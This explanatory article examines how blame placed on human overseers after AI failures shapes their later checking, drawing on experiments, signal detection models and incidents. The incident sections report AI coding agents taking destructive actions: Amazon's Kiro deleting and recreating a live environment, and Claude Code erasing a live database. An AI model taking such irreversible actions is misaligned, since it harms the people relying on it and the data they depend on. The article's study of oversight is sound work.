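# How Blaming Human Operators After AI Incidents Affects Later Oversight

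## Basic ideas about human oversight, error and blame

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning people to check its output and actions, and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong. A radiologist does this when reviewing a scan that software has analysed, and a software engineer does it when approving code changes proposed by an AI program. If the system causes harm anyway, the person who was checking it often gets the blame. That blame could plausibly make later checking more careful, more timid, or worse in some other way. Few researchers have followed AI overseers before and after an episode of blame, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, aviation and experiments on accountability.

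### What an overseer has to do

Suppose a software engineer supervises a coding agent, an AI program that edits files and runs commands on its own but asks for permission before some commands. Most requests are routine. Then the agent asks to run a cleanup script that would delete customer records from a live database. To prevent the loss, the engineer has to notice that this request differs from the forty before it, judge how likely and how bad the damage would be, and refuse. The engineer also has to tell whoever maintains the agent, which is easy to forget, so that it doesn't try the same thing with somebody else.

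*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then watch what their intervention did. Oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that someone has given the overseer the role, and it is effective to the extent that it makes harm rarer or milder. Reporting matters in this scheme because one person seldom controls everything. The engineer works in real time on single actions, and if they can refuse a command but can't repair the agent, they have to pass the problem on. Developers look at patterns across many actions and can retrain or redesign the agent, while compliance staff can enforce rules and contracts.

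The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers, under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers monitor them, interpret their output, override it and stop the system safely. But being able to stop a system is not enough for effective oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (which a sleep-deprived overseer may lack) and the intention to reduce risk.

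People often oversee AI badly even when nobody has blamed them for anything. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent, Claude Code. In each tester's session, one permission request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The announcement promotes that check, and the testers had less to lose than real engineers because they were not working on their own code. But real users also approve 97% of permission requests, while rejecting 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Oversight can therefore start out weak and get weaker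 within an hour or two, even without an incident.

### Blame, accountability, cause and liability

If the engineer approves the script and the records vanish, the approval is one cause of the loss. Other causes are the agent's faulty plan, the manager's decision to give the agent access to a live database, and perhaps an interface that displayed the script's name without its contents. Causal responsibility does not by itself establish that anyone was at fault.

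According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have the power to affect it, sufficient knowledge and self-control. These are also three of their four conditions for effective oversight; the fourth is good intentions. If they are right, an engineer who had no way of seeing what the script did was never in a position to oversee it and, for the same reason, is a poor target for blame.

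Blame means holding a person at fault for a bad outcome, through criticism, discipline, a lawsuit or prosecution. It can be fair or unfair, and people can blame someone whose actions made no difference. Accountability is broader and often milder. Sterz and colleagues take it to be "an obligation to explain and to justify [one's] conduct". An engineer who goes to a review meeting and explains an approval is accountable. If the manager then gives the engineer a written warning, the manager is also blaming the engineer.

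The difference between accountability and blame matters for evidence, because researchers can tell participants that they will have to explain their choices, yet never fault anyone. The results of such experiments concern accountability in general, and applying them to blame requires further argument. The effect of accountability is also unclear. Sterz and colleagues expect it to encourage attention, but they also suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may accept a bad output when they can't think of a good explanation for rejecting it. Both are hypotheses, and both could be true of the same person.

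Legal liability concerns who must pay or face punishment under the law, and it can diverge from all the concepts above. A company may owe damages while its engineer faces only mild disapproval, or an engineer may lose a job over a failure for which no court holds anyone liable. The law on general-purpose AI is unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

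### Automation bias and just culture

Automation bias is a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. It can lead a person to overlook a problem that the system failed to flag, or to follow wrong advice. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on an annotation task. Participants, who faced no threat of blame, corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably.

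Over-reliance, which automation bias can cause, is accepting an output when the available evidence should have led the overseer to reject it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that it is an action, not a feeling, and give the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code despite having the expertise to do otherwise. They regard it as typically unintentional, but fear of blame might also lead people to over-rely deliberately. An engineer might suspect that an agent's script is faulty and approve it anyway, because "the agent recommended it" will sound better afterwards than "I overruled the agent and was wrong". This looks just like automation bias from the outside, but reminding the engineer that AI makes mistakes would not help, because the engineer already suspects one.

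Just culture is a policy about whom to punish. The psychologist James Reason set it out in 1997 as part of a broader "safety culture", in which an organisation gathers information about hazards, encourages people to report them, and changes in response. In a review of incident reporting at airports, the National Academies explain that employees in a just culture still answer for reckless or deliberate acts, but the organisation does not unduly punish unintentional errors. The reasoning is practical as well as moral. Front-line workers see hazards first, and they have little reason to report them if they expect to be reprimanded.

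The rule is easier to state than to apply to the engineer. Reading the script and misjudging it is an honest mistake. Telling the agent to stop asking for permission looks closer to recklessness, but Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have either used the mode that bypasses permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anyone applying Reason's distinction must first decide whether it is reckless to switch off a check that most of one's peers have switched off. Whether programmes built on the distinction improve safety is a separate question.

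### Four ways an overseer might respond

Suppose the engineer reviews 200 of the agent's outputs, 100 wrong and 100 right. Before any blame, the engineer rejects 80 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. The table compares these results with those of three overseers, each showing a different way blame might change an overseer's decisions.

| Overseer | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Decisions correct | Sensitivity (d′) | Override threshold |
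|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before blame | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 85% | 2.1 | 61% |
| Defensive | 95 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 81.5% | 2.1 | 22% |
| Over-reliant | 60 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 78.5% | 2.1 | 85% |
| Disengaged | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 65% | 0.8 | 59% |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions made on imperfect evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it for this kind of work. In this theory, each output looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some faulty scripts look harmless and some harmless ones look alarming. The overseer therefore has to decide how suspicious an output must look before they reject it.

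Two quantities describe the result. Sensitivity is how far apart the wrong and right outputs lie in the overseer's eyes. The override threshold is how probable an error must seem before the overseer rejects. To estimate sensitivity, one needs the hit rate (the share of wrong outputs rejected) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right outputs rejected). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the formula:

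d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Before blame, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. It is also about 2.1 for the defensive overseer (1.64 + 0.47) and the over-reliant one (0.25 + 1.88), but about 0.8 for the disengaged one (0 + 0.84).

So the defensive and over-reliant overseers can tell good outputs from bad as well as before, even though the first catches fifteen more errors and the second misses twenty more. Only their thresholds have changed. Before blame, the engineer rejected an output once an error seemed about 61% likely. The threshold is now 22% for the defensive overseer and 85% for the over-reliant one. These figures assume that half the outputs are wrong and that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width. The disengaged overseer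 has nearly the same threshold as before, 59%, but no longer examines the outputs properly.

The percentage of correct decisions falls in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish between them. A manager who relies on it might send everyone on a course in spotting errors, though people in two of the three cases can spot errors as well as before.

A lower threshold for rejecting outputs is sometimes better. Suppose that only 100 outputs in 10,000 are wrong and that the rejection rates stay as they were. The defensive overseer then catches 95 errors instead of 80, and rejects 3,168 good outputs instead of 990. That is about 145 extra needless rejections for each extra error caught, which may be justified if the errors destroy databases and excessive if they misalign a button.

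The labels in the table describe patterns of decisions, not the motives behind them. Defensive practice means choosing an action because it protects the decision-maker from criticism. In the table it appears as rejecting anything that might later look bad, but where deferring to the system is the safer excuse, a defensive overseer will show the over-reliant pattern instead. Applying the table is also difficult in practice. Even with 100 outputs of each kind, d′ is uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction, and many workplaces never learn which of the accepted outputs were wrong. Anthropic's test gives a hit rate for the testers but no false-alarm rate, so the fall from 17% to 5% could mean that they became less attentive or more ready to click "approve".

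A fourth response is silence, which doesn't show up in these counts. The silent engineer still rejects 80 wrong outputs and 10 right ones and repairs the damage, but tells nobody. Each caught error was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and the developers who could have fixed the agent never hear of it. Fear is only one reason people keep quiet. The National Academies list nine barriers to reporting, including fear of discipline, of teasing by peers and of an investigation, but also confusion about what counts as a near miss. One airport in their review received more reports after it trained its staff, who by the airport's own assessment had not known what to report or how. A shortage of reports is therefore weak evidence of a culture of blame.

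### Separating blame from the error

If the engineer's decisions after the reprimand differ from those before the database incident, the difference can't be credited to the reprimand alone, because the engineer has also just watched the agent destroy a database. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that share decisions between people and machines, describes each perceived machine mistake as increasing the overseer's rejection rate. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise list past errors among the reasons people come to distrust machines and rely on them too little. Some of that distrust may be reasonable, since the engineer has learned something true about the agent. Guilt and shock may also affect the engineer's decisions, and the company may have changed the agent or the review procedure in the meantime.

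Measuring the effect of blame requires a comparison with someone who went through the same failure but wasn't blamed. Suppose the blamed engineer's false alarms rise from 10 to 32 per 100 correct outputs, while those of a colleague who approved an equally destructive script but wasn't blamed rise from 10 to 25. In this invented example, blame accounts for 7 of the engineer's 22 extra false alarms, and the error and its aftermath account for the other 15.

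Comparable pairs of blamed and unblamed overseers are hard to find outside a laboratory. Managers, patients and prosecutors tend to pursue the cases with the worst outcomes, or the people who already seemed careless, so the two groups differ before anyone is blamed. An experimenter can assign a mild reprimand at random but not a prosecution, so evidence on the harshest kinds of blame has to come from real cases, where more serious errors usually come with more severe blame.

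## How blame comes to rest on the person overseeing the system

An overseer is usually the last person who could have stopped a failure, and one of the easiest to identify afterwards. Onlookers therefore tend to blame the overseer first, even if designers and managers had more influence over what happened. Researchers have studied whether onlookers go on to blame anyone else, through histories of famous accidents and through experiments in which people read about a crash and divide up the blame. This research examines blame specifically rather than accountability in general, but it doesn't cover what the blamed overseer does next.

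### The moral crumple zone

The best-known account is Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish thinks the way people design systems and the way journalists cover accidents can cause this unintentionally.

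One of Elish's two main cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed their position. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from a tank that stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

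Elish accepts that the operators made the Three Mile Island accident worse, but objects that accounts of it left out the designers of the control room, the managers who had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the regulators who paid little attention to valve maintenance. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident "primarily" to human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

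The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. By then, the plane's angle to the oncoming air was so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which is the correct response to a stall, the readings became plausible again and the warning came back. All 228 people aboard died. French investigators listed training and the design of the system's feedback among the causes, along with the crew's responses. American news reports led with the pilots, and CNN didn't mention until the second half of its story that Airbus had already started replacing the sensors on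 that model.

Elish also argues that the rules direct blame to the pilot. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So when the handover itself causes an accident, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be counted as having failed. An AI agent that asks for permission puts its user in a similar position. Once an engineer has clicked "approve", the agent has done what was required of it, even if its request was misleading.

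These cases show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. Elish chose them to illustrate an idea, and headlines are only a rough guide to what the public believes. Elish also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When technicians typed commands too quickly, the machine displayed an error, which led them to repeat doses it had already delivered. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and a New York Times headline referred to a "Computer Mistake". Elish attributes this response to the fact that the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months on its causes before the public heard of it. If that is right, operators should be most likely to be blamed when they seem to have had a chance to step in and when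 the news breaks before anyone understands the failure.

### Whom onlookers blame in experiments

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and Bonnefon tested how much the chance to step in affects blame. Participants read about imaginary cars with a main driver and a standby driver, either of which could be a person or a machine. In every story, a pedestrian died. In some, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian, so only the standby driver had made a mistake. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing, so both had made a mistake. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and, in the earlier studies, how much each had caused the death.

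When only one driver had made a mistake, participants in the first two studies gave that driver a blame rating about 60 points higher than the other's. Whether the driver at fault was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. When both had made mistakes, participants in all five studies blamed the person more than the machine, but the size of the gap varied widely between studies.

| Study by Awad and colleagues | Participants | What they read | Extra blame on the human (points out of 100) |
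|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas in which one or five people die | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic news articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic news articles | 2.6 |

The sample that best represents the public gave the smallest gap, 2.6 points. Studies 4 and 5 used the same kind of article, so the realism of the material can't explain the drop from 10.7 points. The change of sample probably does. The 2.6-point gap is statistically significant but too small to matter much to a lawyer choosing a jury.

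The same experiments show a larger effect that fits Elish's idea better. In Study 2, participants gave a machine that failed to avoid the pedestrian 75.6 points of blame when it drove alone, and 59.5 when a person on standby also failed to act. In Study 1, the machine driving the car got 68 points when another machine was on standby and 57.2 when a person was. The driving machine behaved identically in each comparison, so adding a human overseer who failed took 11 to 16 points of blame off it, which is roughly the protection a crumple zone provides. Awad and colleagues didn't include fully automated cars in their representative sample, though, so this reduction could shrink there too.

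However, people put most of the blame on the machine when it drives alone or overrides a person who was driving correctly. Awad and colleagues think crashes caused by such overrides might alarm the public more than they should. Earlier studies reviewed in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that responsibility shifts to the vehicle or its manufacturer if the occupant has no steering wheel, pedals or button with which to take over. So humans get the blame when they have a control they could have used, but not as a general rule.

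Beckers and colleagues studied whether onlookers care about the difference between having a control and being able to use it in time. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about Robyn, whose car has been driving itself without trouble for a long time when it suddenly prompts Robyn to take over. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes. Depending on the story, Robyn had been paying full attention, had been using the entertainment system for a short or a long time, or had drifted into thoughts about dinner or a holiday. Participants rated how aware Robyn was, how able Robyn was to take control, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were.

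Participants held Robyn mainly responsible, rating the car about 65 points lower and the manufacturer about 56 points lower. They understood that a distracted driver is less aware and less able to take over, but this didn't lead them to assign less responsibility to Robyn or more to the car or the manufacturer. Whether Robyn had chosen the distraction also made little difference. Many explained their ratings by saying that a driver who decides to use such a car should expect it to fail, or that the manual makes the driver's duty clear.

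Beckers and colleagues regard this as a mismatch, because they think people should be held less responsible when they have less ability to control the outcome. This argument may be weaker for drivers who choose to do something else. We don't excuse drunk drivers for their slow reactions, since being drunk is what they did wrong, and the same could apply to someone reading the news at the wheel. The stories about daydreaming are better evidence of a mismatch, since minds wander involuntarily during monotonous supervision. The story in which Robyn stays attentive is better evidence still, because participants blamed this driver somewhat less than the distracted ones, but far more than the car or its maker. Most participants had never or rarely driven a partly automated vehicle, so they may not have known how hard it is to keep watching one.

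Avery found the same tendency, with a starker contrast, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*. Thirty people eligible for jury service in the US each read sixteen reports of accidents in which a car's AI had told the driver to take over. The reports differed in how often the driver got practice, how hard the situation was and how long before the accident the handover happened. On a scale from 0 (definitely the driver's fault) to 100 (definitely the AI's), the average rating was 12.5, and no report averaged above 28. Two more groups of thirty gave almost the same ratings when the scale set the driver against the AI's developers (12.5) or the company behind it (15.4). Because a single scale forces participants to trade one party's fault against the other's, these ratings don't show that they thought the company was innocent.

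Avery's second experiment is closer to ordinary AI oversight, because the human reviews a recommendation and has the final say. An AI recommends bail of $40,000 for a young Black man when $5,000 would be more usual, and a judge follows the recommendation. The man can't pay and spends a long time in jail before the case collapses. The 130 participants read either this story or the same one with a human expert in place of the AI. The average fault rating was 37.6 when the AI gave the advice, which is on the judge's side of the midpoint, and 46.8 when the human expert did, which is close to an even split. The judge had the same authority in both stories, so authority alone can't account for the difference. Avery suggests that people hesitate to fault something they don't regard as capable of moral judgement, but the correlation between perceived moral capacity and fault was weak.

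In a follow-up with 80 people, half also read an explanation of how handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage. They averaged 49.4, against 38.3 for the rest. This is encouraging for anyone who instructs juries or runs incident reviews. But the text they read was fairly explicit that such arrangements set people up to fail, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The study needs repeating with a larger group and a more neutral text.

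All these experiments, and the mock-jury studies of doctors who use AI, ask strangers to judge short hypothetical stories. A manager judging a real incident knows the people involved, may have approved the system, and might be criticized next. That could make real blame milder or harsher than the experiments suggest.

### How support tools change what overseers feel responsible for

Companies often give unreliable overseers more help, including software that removes dangerous options. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined how such software affects how responsible overseers feel. In the study, 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds in each to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a support system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action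 was always among those left, except in a final emergency in which every action led to a crash.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, and felt that they knew less about the situation and had contributed less to the outcome. Those with two, four or six options didn't differ from one another, which suggests that people can lose most of their options and still feel responsible, as long as they have a choice left. The support improved decisions only when it left a single option, so the version that made the drone safer also made people feel less responsible.

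Participants with one option could still have refused it, but refusals were rare in every group (under 2% of all decisions), probably because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call this kind of option a pseudo-choice and warn designers against adding one just to keep a human formally responsible.

Faas and colleagues measured how responsible overseers felt, whereas Avery, like Beckers and colleagues, measured how responsible onlookers held someone else. If the results carry over to real workplaces, an engineer whose only real option is to click "approve" may feel little responsibility for a failure, while others hold the engineer responsible for clicking the button. The engineer would probably see the blame as unjust, which is one way blame could harm later oversight more than the error did. No experiment has yet tested that step.

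### When blaming the overseer is fair

Overseers can still deserve blame. Sterz and colleagues' three conditions for moral responsibility provide most of a test for when they do. The overseer must have had a real opportunity to prevent the harm, and must have known, or been able to find out, that they needed to act. The failure must also have been within their control. It also helps to ask whether other competent people with the same job, screen and workload would have done better. If most would have made the same mistake, replacing the overseer won't fix much, and the blame probably belongs with whoever set up the job.

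Blaming the overseer can also be fair but incomplete. An overseer who deserves a third of the blame may receive all of it, which is unjust because the others responsible escape blame.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who blamed himself after an AI incident, is a fairly clear example of deserved blame. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent erased the live system, including a database with years of course records. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not identify what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. He later wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and execute the changes from start to finish. He meets the conditions for deserved blame because he ran the project, chose how much freedom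 to give the agent and could have reviewed its plan first.

Overseers who work for large organisations control much less. Three cases, at Uber, Amazon and Meta, show how public blame falls on them. Nobody measured later oversight in any of these cases, so the cases can't show whether the blame made anyone more careful, more timid or quieter.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down until just before the impact. In the following days, as Elish recounts, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that charges against the driver were possible.

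A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Two months after the crash, a preliminary report by federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board described how Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The modified Volvo had its own emergency braking, which was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites an assessment that the Volvo's system would have stopped the car in time. In its final report in 2019, the board said the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because of a personal phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors,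 and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.

By the test above, the driver deserves some blame. The driver's whole job was to watch the road, and the driver could have chosen not to look at a phone. The board concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least make the collision less severe. So this is not a pure moral crumple zone, in which the operator could have done nothing. But Uber had turned off a backup, relied on one person to stay alert through long uneventful stretches, and done little to check that person's attention. Decades of research had shown that people do this kind of monitoring badly. The investigators held both the driver and the company responsible, but only the driver faced criminal punishment.

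### Amazon's outages

In December 2025 a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make certain changes. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the agent determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that, according to the sources, the AI tools had the same permissions as human staff but their work hadn't gone through the usual approval. A senior AWS employee quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

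Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of 39 regions, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company also told journalists that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

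The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Financial Times described what the agent did and Amazon described why nothing stopped it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The label "user error" covers the excessive permissions that let the agent delete a live system, but not the agent's judgment that deleting it was a sensible repair, which was also a cause.

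It is also unclear which user Amazon meant. If the engineer had knowingly widened the agent's access, some blame would be fair. If somebody else had set up the role and the engineer didn't know how much it allowed, the phrase shifts blame for an administrator's mistake to the engineer. Amazon responded by introducing mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that it saw a gap in its own procedures. Management had also set a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool and was tracking adoption, according to Engadget. The blame was mild compared with the Tempe case, as Amazon's statement didn't identify the engineer or mention any discipline.

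A similar argument broke out in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping website failed several times. An internal document prepared for a meeting about the failures first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, published by The Decoder, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

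Amazon denied this, saying that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false and that only one of the incidents had involved AI. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again cited "user error", but this time added that its own systems had allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have.

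Whether the engineer deserved blame depends on what the tool displayed. The mistake was avoidable if the engineer could see that the advice came from an old page and had time to check it. But if the tool showed only a confident answer, the engineer's position was closer to that of the operators at Three Mile Island, who acted on a misleading gauge. Colleagues might not have done better. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, a company that sells code-checking software, 96% didn't trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it.

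If the sign-off rule did exist, it would have changed who was exposed to blame as well as how much checking took place, because a senior engineer who approves a junior colleague's AI-assisted change becomes the last person to review it. How well that engineer could review changes would depend on how many arrived each day and how much time there was to read them.

### Meta's data exposure

Also in March 2026, an engineer at Meta followed inaccurate technical advice that an AI agent had posted on an internal forum. As a result, employees without the right permissions could see company and user data for almost two hours. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had done nothing except answer a question, and that the exposure wouldn't have happened if the engineer had known better or done other checks.

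The remark is probably true, but it doesn't settle who was at fault, because almost any accident would have gone differently if the last person involved had known better. The spokesperson also noted that a label identified the answer as automated, which supports placing some blame on the engineer, who had reason to be cautious. But Meta had put the agent in a place where employees go for help, and its systems let one engineer's mistaken change expose sensitive data. A fair judgement would require knowing what checks Meta expected, whether engineers normally made them, and whether any of them would have revealed the error before the data was visible.

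## How expected blame changes the choice to follow or override an AI

Amazon and Meta each pointed to an engineer who had trusted an AI too much. Colleagues who read such statements have a reason to reject more of what AI systems propose. But an overseer who expects more trouble for contradicting a system than for following it has a reason to reject less. A simple model shows when to expect each response, and studies of mock jurors and bail judges partly test it. Nearly all of this evidence concerns blame that people might face in the future.

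### The override threshold

An overseer can err by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one. Let p be the overseer's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong. Accepting a wrong output does harm H and brings the overseer blame a. Rejecting a right one does harm K and brings blame o. In this model, harm and blame share a single scale, and the overseer wants to keep their total low.

If the overseer accepts, the expected cost is p(H + a), because accepting costs something only when the AI is wrong. If they override, it is (1 − p)(K + o). Overriding is the better choice when

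p(H + a) > (1 − p)(K + o)

which rearranges to

p > (K + o) / (H + a + K + o)

The fraction on the right is the override threshold, which moved from 61% to 22% or 85% in the earlier example of 200 outputs. The table gives the threshold when the two mistakes are equally harmful (H = K = 10).

| Blame for accepting a wrong output (a) | Blame for rejecting a right output (o) | Override threshold | Expected cost to the overseer when p = 50% |
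|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 5 |
| 0 | 20 | 75% | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 25% | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 50% | 15 |

Without blame, the overseer overrides whenever they think the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. Blame for overriding raises the probability of error needed to override to 75%. An overseer who thinks an output is 70% likely to be wrong will then accept it, although accepting has an expected harm of 7 and overriding only 3. This over-reliance is deliberate, because the overseer's opinion of the AI hasn't changed. Blame for accepting lowers the threshold to 25%, so the overseer rejects outputs that they think are 70% likely to be right.

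When both mistakes bring blame of 20, the threshold returns to 50% and the overseer makes the same decisions as before. But their expected loss in an evenly balanced case rises from 5 to 15, because either choice could bring blame. If only one mistake brings blame, the overseer can avoid it by choosing the other option, so the expected loss stays at 5 in the middle rows. The model therefore predicts that blame for both mistakes will make leaving the role attractive, and a manager who tracks only decisions won't anticipate the departures.

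The threshold depends on the ratio of K + o to H + a, so blame proportional to harm leaves it unchanged. Equal blame for both mistakes leaves it unchanged only if the harms are also equal. Suppose that accepting a bad script destroys a database (H = 100) and rejecting a good one wastes an afternoon (K = 10). Without blame, the overseer should reject a script once the chance of error exceeds about 9%. Adding 20 points of blame to each mistake (o = a = 20) raises the threshold to 20%, so the overseer starts accepting scripts with a 15% chance of destroying the database.

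Expected blame also depends on whether anyone discovers the mistake. People notice a deleted database within minutes, but they may never learn that the script an engineer refused was harmless, so here o is small whatever the manager thinks of needless overrides. In medicine, a wrong override can be easier to discover. If software flags a shadow on a scan and the radiologist dismisses it, the flag may stay on file until the patient's cancer becomes obvious, and a lawyer can then show that the radiologist had a warning.

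### What the model leaves out

The model's main omission is the overseer's effort. It treats p as given, but an overseer who fears blame might examine the output more closely, which would improve their sensitivity.

A small extension shows when that should happen. Suppose a careful check would reveal for certain whether the output is wrong, and take a routine case in which p is 5% and H and K are both 10. An overseer who expects no blame will accept the output, with an expected loss of 0.5, so the check is worth 0.5 to them. If they expect blame of 20 for accepting a wrong output, the expected loss rises to 1.5, and so does the value of the check. Blame for overriding doesn't change the check's value, because without the check the overseer would accept anyway.

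Blame for overriding can also remove an operator's selfish reason to check, because most checks don't give certainty. If reading the script carefully could raise the engineer's suspicion from 5% to 60% at most, and the engineer won't override below 75%, the reading can't change the decision. So where an AI is usually right, blame for missed errors might increase vigilance somewhat, but blame for needless overrides should reduce it.

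The model also leaves out the option of asking a colleague, and it assumes that overseers know how much blame each mistake would bring. An overseer may have a high threshold for reasons other than fear of blame. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a study of AI-assisted decisions, attributes systematic over-reliance partly to "a misalignment of incentives" built into the usual design of such tasks. People who gain nothing by thinking hard about a suggestion may accept it even when they expect no blame.

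### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

In the model, overseers rely too much on the AI when they expect more blame for a mistaken override than for a mistaken acceptance. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, measured something close to those two kinds of blame. They recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of 1,356, excluding the rest mainly because they failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system that the hospital routinely used recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

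The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so the advice was always wrong when accepted and right when rejected. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with lower ratings implying more liability.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts use juries. The table shows the average ratings.

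| Who judged | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
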